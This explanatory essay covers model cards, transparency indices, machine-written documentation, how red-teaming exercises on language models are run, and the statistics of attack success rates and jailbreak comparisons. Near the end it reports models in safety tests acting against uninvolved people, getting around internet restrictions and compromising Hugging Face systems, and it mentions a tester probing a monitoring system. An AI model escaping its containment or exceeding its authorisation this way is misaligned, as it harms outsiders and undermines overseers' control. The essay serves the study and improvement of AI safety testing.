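This doesn't show that a longer card makes a model popular. Teams with money and a good model tend to write more, and popular models get more questions, which someone then answers in the card. The features Wu and colleagues counted also mostly help engineers run the model, so a card can have plenty of code examples without saying who might be harmed.

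When Chae and colleagues counted safety terms instead, they found no meaningful association with downloads among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. All of these models are popular, which makes any association harder to find. But in a much wider sample of 123,013 model cards, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, found that completeness rose with popularity overall, though it was lower for text generation models, by far the most common kind. Users seem to reward cards that help them get started, and market pressure alone probably won't produce the sections on limits and harms.

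### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, grades large developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build products on. A company gets a point for each of 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the first edition, in 2023, covered ten companies and that the lowest score was 12.

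The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. For the 2024 edition, companies sent the researchers reports about themselves, which contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so most of the rise could have come from researchers asking companies directly. The average then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists 41. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

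It would be easy to conclude that companies became a third less open in a year, but both the companies and the questions had changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new among the 13 companies. The lowest score was 14, for Midjourney and xAI. Thirteen companies averaging 40 have 520 points between them. If all four newcomers had scored only 14, the other nine would have averaged

(520 − 4 × 14) / 9 ≈ 52.

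That is still below 58, so the newcomers account for at most about 12 of the 18 points. Some companies from the 2024 edition had also dropped out, which makes the comparison even harder.

The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, which is harder to allow for. The researchers added some on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and made several old ones stricter. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Both companies were scored in both years, so newcomers can't explain these falls, but stricter indicators could explain part of them. Measuring how much would require scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators. IBM scored 95 on the new indicators, so a high score is possible. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize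 it. The gap between scores of 95 and 14 supports this conclusion better than the fall in the average does.

Scores also depend heavily on which topics the scorer emphasizes. Meta was among the developers that scored about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas, but it scored 31 in the index, which was published the same month. The Atlas gives most weight to safety topics, which large developers write about at length. The index includes many questions that developers prefer not to answer, about how they built their models and how people use them. A buyer who sees only one of these scores could easily misjudge the company.

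### Cards for people who adapt a model

A company that adapts an open-weight model may never speak to the original developer, so it depends heavily on the model card. Chae and colleagues argue that current cards are inadequate for such companies. Of the 500 open-weight models they examined in January 2026, all but two had a card, and 376 cards contained some safety term. But the safety sections often gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested the model or what kind of attack made it fail. Only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do.

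Chae and colleagues also complain that open-source licences often override developers' limits on use. Most of the 500 models have standard licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. A developer that forbids certain uses in a separate document is trying to withdraw rights it has already granted. Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, have a usage policy that neither their cards nor their licences mention. Chae and colleagues want a fuller safety card, a standard use policy, and AI-specific licences that make the policy binding.

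The figure for safety content is less reliable than it looks. It comes from a search for keywords from a list of risks by the US standards agency NIST, so a card that mentions bias only to admit that nobody tested for it counts the same as one with ten pages of results. The count therefore probably overstates the cards' safety content, which helps the study's argument. It can also understate what a developer reported, if the safety results are in a separate paper.

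A bigger difficulty is that missing information matters only if somebody would have used it. Retraining changes a model, so anyone who adapts one has to test whether its refusals survived, however well the original was documented. But testing can't easily reveal which other models supplied the training examples or shaped the refusals. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for a model's ancestry, which is easy for the developer to disclose and which the developer may be the only one to know. It is weaker for use policies because, as Chae and colleagues concede, developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to see what happens to the copies, let alone stop it.

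### Letting a language model write the card

A language model could write model cards when busy developers don't. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built one tool that rearranges an existing card under standard headings and another that writes a new card from a model's files and any paper about it. They tested both on 48 Hugging Face models. The first tool worked well, with the median card losing 4.5% of its individual facts.

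The researchers scored how similar the new cards were in meaning to the developers' own, and checked the facts. Similarity averaged about 0.9. Of the 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The tool did worse on caveats and recommendations, which require judgement. Of the inputs, the paper about the model mattered most, and configuration files made almost no difference.

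These results are probably close to the best case. Toma and colleagues began with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those whose cards had at least 1,000 words, among other conditions. Such models tend to have papers, careful owners and many users who report mistakes. The tool would have the least information to work from on an obscure model with a few files and no description, which is where a card is most needed.

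The larger benchmark, MetaGAI by Zhang and colleagues, has a different weakness in that language models wrote its reference cards, using each item's paper, code and Hugging Face page. It covers 2,541 models and datasets, too many for people to document by hand. Two experts rated a sample of 100 and gave the finished cards about 4.1 out of 5 on average, against 3.3 for an unedited draft. That is respectable, but matching these references only shows that a program writes like other language models, and it may share their mistakes. When three models drafted the same card, their answers were especially similar under ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence, which left the models with nothing to report.

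A language model can copy an accuracy figure or a licence from the record, but it can't supply what was never recorded, such as the team's decision to go ahead despite worries about misuse, or the result of a test nobody ran. AdaQE-CG, a card-writing system from the same group, fills some of the gaps with text based on the cards of similar models. The resulting cards read better and score better, which worries critics of copied documentation. Readers can't tell a plausible limitation borrowed from another model from a tested one, whereas a blank field would at least have prompted them to ask.

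### The developer's word against a public record

Critics usually object that developers write this documentation about themselves and nobody checks it. The large counts don't address that objection, because the researchers recorded whether a topic was present, not whether the statements about it were true. Defenders reply that a published claim is still more useful than a private one, since outsiders can test it, quote it back and hold the company to it.

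Some evidence supports the reply. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because charts named the wrong version of the model. Anthropic also corrected the Opus 4.6 card, where it had written that a promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. It changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the promise's original wording. The added word narrows the promise, and outsiders can see that because both versions were public.

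Anthropic's finding on AI research was easier to dispute. Its September card said the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, which was one of its two reasons for finding that the model had not crossed a risk threshold. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its November model, Mowshowitz objected, citing a METR report from a few days earlier that estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. He could do so because Anthropic had published a number that he could compare with an independent estimate, whereas he had to ask what the number was for the second biological threshold.

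So the reply works for specific claims that outsiders can check, but the criticism stands for the rest, including almost everything about training data. Enforcement can also discourage disclosure, because false statements are easier to catch than omissions. A developer that publishes 200 detailed pages takes more risk than one that publishes six vague ones, and one that publishes nothing takes the least, unless the law requires disclosure. Chae and colleagues note that EU and Californian rules require it for the most powerful models.

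## How a red-teaming exercise is run

Much of the safety evidence in a system card comes from red teaming. Readers can't judge that evidence without knowing how the testers worked, because two teams can test the same model and get different results.

### From military planning to chatbots

Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Roman Catholic Church's devil's advocates, who argued the case against a proposed saint. It also mentions war games, which armies used to test their plans, and the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles. Computer security specialists took up the practice later. Governments and the press portrayed hackers as criminals in the 1980s, but in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about the need for stronger security.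 By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws.

A security red team examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the job "was not to attack models" but to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment. AI red teams usually only type prompts into a model and try to get a bad answer. Some people with a security background think that calling this red teaming ignores what other fields have learned.

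*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, describes an early attempt to automate the work. The researchers used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot and another to decide which replies were offensive. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word, so most of them targeted the same weakness.

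For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to "behave badly". The assistant ran on four kinds of model in three sizes. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by an automatic harmlessness score, but the other kinds did not. The testers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The hardest models to attack generated 16 answers and offered only the least harmful, though they often resisted attacks by being evasive.

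In August 2023, members of the public red-teamed language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House account, describes the event as the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight suppliers of models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a US law. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they believed they had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702. The following year's organisers wanted participants to find major flaws in a model instead of one-off successes, according to CSET's *How I Won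 DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

### What an exercise is for

A developer may run a red-teaming exercise to find failures that nobody foresaw, test a particular safeguard, decide whether to release a product, or produce a figure it can compare with others, but no single design does all of these well.

Testers need a loose brief and varied backgrounds to find unforeseen failures. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let testers choose their own topics. This kind of exercise produces a collection of examples, but the share of attempts that succeeded means little because nobody controlled what the testers tried.

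Testing a safeguard requires a named target, skilled people and a record of how long they took. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, argues that no system is foolproof. The aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, so the hours testers spend matter as well as the outcome. In March 2026, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

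When a red-teaming exercise informs a release decision, the developer should set a threshold in advance, test a version close to the one customers will get, and leave time for repairs. If the exercise ends the day before launch, the developer can respond to a bad result only by delaying the launch, which managers will be reluctant to do.

Measuring models against each other requires the same attempts and the same judge for every model, so testers can't improvise. The DEF CON exercise would have been a poor basis for comparison because the data did not identify which company's model had produced which answer, and the models were not equivalent. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others whole systems with extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' report as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative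 AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Bullwinkel and colleagues regard benchmarks as the right tool for comparison. Benchmarks cover only harms that somebody has already defined, but they take much less human effort than red teaming.

Organisers often leave the purpose of a red-teaming exercise vague. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found significant questions about what "red teaming" means. They warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", and wrote a bank of questions for organisers to answer.

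### One exercise, step by step

Singh and colleagues reduce most exercises to four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence. A careful exercise has more steps. Suppose the bank that wanted a customer chatbot has bought one and decides to test the finished product before any customer uses it.

A red-teaming exercise starts with the *scope and threat model*, which states in writing what is being tested, who might misuse it or be harmed, how, and with what result. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the result and working backwards, because a team that starts from its favourite attacks is less likely to find problems that matter in practice. The bank's list might include a fraudster who obtains another customer's details and a pensioner who moves her savings on the chatbot's advice. The pensioner's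 case involves no attacker, so teams that imagine only hostile users will miss it. Another common mistake is to examine only the model. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's team found a serious security hole in an outdated piece of ordinary software.

The threat model determines the *choice of testers*. The bank needs people who can recognise a failure, which can be difficult. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that they knew enough to judge the answers. None of the crowdworkers asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included code. The bank should probably recruit someone who knows the rules on financial advice, a security specialist and a few people who resemble its customers.

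The bank next decides how much access to give testers. They may get the same chat window as customers, a direct connection to the model, a version with some safeguards removed, or even the company's internal records. Whatever the level of access, everyone should test the same identified version. The usual mistake is to test a version that customers will never use. With more access, testers can learn why something failed, but they may also spend time on failures that no outsider could cause.

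The organisers' *instructions* cover what to look for, what is off limits and when to stop. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found 13 ways the instructions or their setting varied. Time limits, for instance, ran from 30 minutes to two weeks. A vague brief scatters the testers' effort, and a very narrow one discourages them from following up anything odd.

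During the *attempts*, the team should log everything, including the failures, so that it can calculate a success rate later. Ganguli and colleagues asked each tester to describe the plan before starting, and showed two answers at every turn, which gave the tester two chances to catch a bad one. However, they paid by the task, and some workers found that they could reuse one sentence and swap in different words. Teams also often make the mistake of trying each prompt only once, even though a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times.

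*Judging* means deciding which attempts succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample of conversations that the testers had already rated. Agreement was between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the rating scale and whose ratings they included, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 30% of 76 red-teaming papers did not define harm, and that eight automated judges rated identical answers differently. The bank should write down its rule for judging beforehand, including whether "many people your age choose this fund" counts as a recommendation.

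A simple count treats every failure alike, so the team also has to rank failures by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues find this easier for ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce and explain. With a harmful answer, the team may not know how often it will recur, what caused it or whether everyone would call it harmful. They think the same answer is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. On that view, one piece of bad pension advice given to an ordinary customer is more serious than ten rude jokes that a tester took great effort to extract, even if the jokes would attract worse publicity.

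*Repair* is usually done by people outside the red team. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. In the video-processing case, the engineers updated the faulty component and cut it off from the network. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to fix. A patch may block one wording and leave the weakness in place, or it may go too far. Singh and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. The system had been adding terms about diversity to users' requests without telling them, so that, for example, not every picture of a chief executive would show a white man.

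A *retest* should include ordinary questions and new attempts as well as the old ones. If the bank only replays the attempts that worked, it learns only whether those attempts still work, and it might not notice that the chatbot now refuses to discuss savings accounts at all. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and repair. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) also recommend repeating tests, especially after a structural change to the product.

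The final *report* should describe what the team tried as well as what it found. It should include the threat model, the model version, the testers' access and instructions, the number of attempts, who or what judged the results, and any fixes still to be made. Many reports omit most of this. Ganguli and colleagues point out that organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private, since the material is offensive and may be embarrassing. A better reason to withhold exact prompts is that they could help real attackers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers who can't publish their instructions should at least describe their main features.

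### Who should do the testing

| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High per attempt | Deep within their field, but few attempts | Good for skilled attackers, poor for ordinary users |
| General public | Low per attempt, though a large event takes much organising | Many backgrounds and languages, uneven across topics | Good for everyday use |
| Automated testers | Very low per attempt | Huge numbers of attempts, often repetitive | Uncertain, and dependent on how people set them up |
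| Mixed teams | In between | Potentially the widest | Good if people choose the targets and check the results |

Manual testing costs much more than automated testing. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, all 38,961 attempts would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in pay. Half a million attempts, to match the number of questions in DeepMind's main test, would have cost at least $750,000. Srivastava and colleagues, who work at the IT company Infosys, conclude that manual testing is too slow and expensive to repeat often. They favour using automation to support human experts.

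People and programs find different failures, and a bank would want to know about both kinds, so cost alone can't settle which to use. Perez and colleagues compared their model-written questions with a set written by paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive, compared with 2% to 19% of the model-written ones, depending on the method. The programs more often got an offensive reply without provoking the chatbot.

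Having many testers doesn't guarantee wide coverage. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attempts. At DEF CON, the credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, but only 191 went to the challenge on overcorrection, where a model answers inconsistently because it is too cautious about a minority group. Testers prefer some challenges to others, so an organiser who wants even coverage has to assign topics or pay more for the unpopular ones.

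Public testers have a clearer advantage where local knowledge matters. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the DEF CON report, argued that public events capture more diverse perspectives than the typical professional red team, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found*. In late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Google worked with communities in sub-Saharan Africa to test image generators. Aroyo and Smith-Loud explain in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (2024) that such testers can catch rare problems that standard tests may overlook.

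Microsoft has moved towards mixed teams. By October 2024 its red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, too many to do by hand. It built PyRIT, a free tool that writes variations on a prompt, runs attempts and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring good enough for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they relied on specialists. They also wanted people to judge how a chatbot treats a user in distress, and were drafting guidelines for this with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

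Their evidence consists of eight lessons and five case studies from one company, which had good reason to present its methods favourably. It doesn't show how many more failures a mixed team finds for the same money. Still, the division of labour is sensible. The bank could use software to try thousands of variations and leave its financial advisers to choose the targets and read the doubtful answers.

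### How much the instructions matter

Feffer and colleagues suspected that organisers partly determine their results when they write the instructions. To test this, they took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022 and one involving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacking model then produced 100 attempts from each version and used them against five target models:

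45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attempts.

Of these, 20,812 gave usable results, and a single model judged them all. The kind of harm that the organisers chose to name in the instructions affected success nearly as much as the choice of target model. The kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and the target model by about 1.31. If 17% of attempts would otherwise succeed, increases of these sizes would raise the success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively.

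Part of this effect reflects the type of harm being tested more than the wording. Developers guard against some harms more heavily than others, so a team should expect different results when it asks about psychological harm than when it asks about physical harm. The choice among the five original texts is closer to a pure difference in wording, and it had a smaller effect, a factor of about 1.16, after the researchers adjusted for examples and definitions of harm.

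Including examples or an explicit definition of harm in the instructions also seemed to matter. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% with an explicit definition of harm and 18.7% without one. But these comparisons are between just five instruction texts, so other differences between the texts may explain the gaps.

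The comparison between harms and models is also rough, because it covers only three kinds of harm and five models, three from the company Mistral and two from the GLM family. The choice of model might have mattered more in a more varied group. The experiment involved no human testers, although all five texts came from exercises for people, who might have used their own experience to fill gaps in the instructions. However, the researchers found the same effects of detail, length, examples and definitions when they repeated the work with a leading proprietary model, once as attacker and once as target.

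If a bank's instructions to its testers never mention pensions and nobody reports bad pension advice, that is weak evidence that the chatbot gives none. A reader who sees only the attack success rate can't tell whether any tester asked about pensions.

### Harm from the tests

Red teamers may spend hours reading disturbing material, some of which they prompted themselves. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. The reviewers who rated conversations afterwards could preview each one and skip it. In an optional survey, reviewers reported low levels of negative emotion, and some described the work as fun. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who found the work upsetting could have left early or ignored the survey. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers stop when they need to and supporting their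 mental health.

Automation reduces people's exposure to harmful content but doesn't eliminate it. Feffer and colleagues used models to write and judge all their attempts, but still came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read some of the output themselves.

Tests can also harm outsiders, now that models can operate computers on their own. In July 2026, models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the tests, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Charnock and colleagues report that, during internal testing at OpenAI, models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Anyone who tests such a model therefore needs to contain it first. AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

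## What a red-team result can prove

A red-teaming exercise proves more when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If a tester can repeatedly get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, the chatbot certainly has that flaw, but if no tester manages it, the team may have missed a way to do it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, warns that readers often treat a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

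A clean result is still useful, because it limits how common a failure can be.

### The limit after a clean run

Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of trials and that the trials are independent. It passes any one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes all *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 trials is about 0.5%, so a reader who sees a clean run can reasonably reject that rate. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59%, and a clean run gives no good reason to reject that rate.

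The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 trials it gives 3/520, or about 0.58%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 trials. To rule out a rate of 1%, a team needs 299 trials (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, rounded up). Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

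Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on the use. If customers asked the bank's chatbot 100,000 questions a year, that rate would mean about 570 failures, and the chatbot could still have passed the test.

The bound also applies only to the kind of trial the team ran. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This is partly deliberate, since the test prompts were meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But finding no failures on attack prompts puts no limit on how often a model gives bad advice in response to innocent questions.

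### When trials are not independent

Many test prompts come in families, with one template reworded many times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so 25 versions of a prompt give less information than 25 unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur considers this a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for published figures, but either method raises the bound.

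Skilled human testers create a more serious problem. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start again without knowing what happened before. Kaur thinks the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in its own favour is to count each message as a trial.

A developer can also publish a count that doesn't match the claim readers care about. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful, so readers can't use the card to calculate the failure rate for responses,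 which are what users receive.

### How far a result should change a reader's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell a reader how much to change an existing opinion. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two rival hypotheses. Suppose that the system fails either at an unacceptable rate *p*₁ or at a lower, acceptable rate *p*₀. The likelihood ratio for a clean run of *n* trials is

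[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

If the ratio is 1, the result is equally probable either way and is no evidence. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours the lower rate. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

A reader multiplies their starting odds on the higher rate by this ratio. If they began by thinking the two rates equally likely, they should now give the higher one a probability of 0.77/1.77, or about 44%. With one failure in the same 520 trials, the ratio would have been 1.54 and the probability 61%.

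The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of rates. The last two columns show the chance that the system has the higher rate, for a reader who initially put that chance at 50%.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | After no failures in 520 trials | After one failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

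When failures are very rare, a clean run is very weak evidence about which of two possible failure rates is correct, while a single failure is much stronger evidence. The clean run becomes the stronger evidence when failures are more common. For 520 trials and a lower rate that is half the higher one, Kaur finds that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. More trials would lower that threshold.

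Kaur presents this as good news for benchmarks, since at a rate of 1% a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because at that rate one failure also counts in the system's favour. A system that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 trials, and one that fails 0.5% of the time two or three times, so a single failure suggests the lower rate. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the system only when the higher of the two rates is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

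These figures concern how often a system fails. A reproduced failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run about whether the system can fail at all. The likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure is 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm, so a procedure that raises a false alarm 1% of the time gives a ratio of 100. When failures are rare, the ratio for a clean run stays close to 1.

### Tests that break everything

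The same formula works for skilled attacks, with the two rates now being the chances that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and a safe one. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, but fails to break the bank's chatbot. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which would reduce a 50% suspicion that the chatbot is unsafe to 10%. With a fixed set of prompts, and failure rates of 0.1% for unsafe systems and 0.05% for safe ones, the same reduction would take about 4,400 trials without a failure.

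If the campaign breaks 90% of safe systems as well, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and the chatbot's survival is no evidence of whether it is safe. How informative a test is therefore depends on how much its attack success rate differs between safe and unsafe systems, not on how high that rate is.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them. The rate for safe systems is even harder to measure, because testers would first have to know that a system is safe.

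### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these standards to eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%.

It takes more prompts to show that one model is safer than another. If a new model cuts a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. For a common harm, with a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

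The required number of trials also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It would need 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. For even rarer harms, Kaur argues that people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

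The audit assesses the suites' size and doesn't rank their quality. Kaur treated the prompts as independent and assumed the same failure rates for every suite. Those rates were based on published estimates, which are sparse for frontier models. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but the main conclusion is robust. A few hundred prompts are enough to test for a failure that happens once in a hundred trials, but far too few for one that happens once in ten thousand.

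### When attack success rates are comparable

Developers and researchers often compare attack success rates to argue that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. An attack success rate is an estimate, like an opinion poll's estimate of how a country would vote. What it estimates depends on the threat model, the goals testers pursue (such as getting help with a phishing website) and what counts as success, which in practice the judge decides.

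Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions for comparing rates. *Conceptual coherence* means it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates estimate. A medical researcher, for example, would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. *Measurement validity* means each rate accurately measures the quantity it should.

Unequal retries make a comparison incoherent. If an attack works 1% of the time and a tester makes 392 attempts, the chance that at least one works is

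1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Jailbreaks are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. One published study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. But it used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own method, and only one response to each request for the rival.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that experiment on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, including the one used originally. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% under most of the settings that the study had said made models more vulnerable, so retries explained most of the apparent increase. In another test, they gave a model 160 plain requests 50 times each, with its answers set to be more random than usual, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier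 comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Counting retries is reasonable, since a real attacker can also try again, but a rate over 50 attempts should not be compared with a rate for single attempts. For the bank, the 50-attempt rate is probably the better guide to a determined fraudster, and the single-attempt rate is the better guide to an ordinary customer.

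An imperfect judge can distort a comparison even when testers treat both systems alike. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, systems A and B each fail on exactly half of the attempts, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes. It catches 76% of A's failures and wrongly flags 16% of A's harmless answers, while for B the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured attack success rates are

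A: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%

B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

B looks more dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Something similar happens with real judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

Testers can correct for these errors if people check a sample of each system's answers. The testers subtract the judge's false alarm rate from the measured rate, then divide the result by the difference between the share of real failures the judge catches and its false alarm rate. For B, that gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%, which is the true rate. Few jailbreak studies report the judge's errors for each system, so readers usually can't make this correction themselves.

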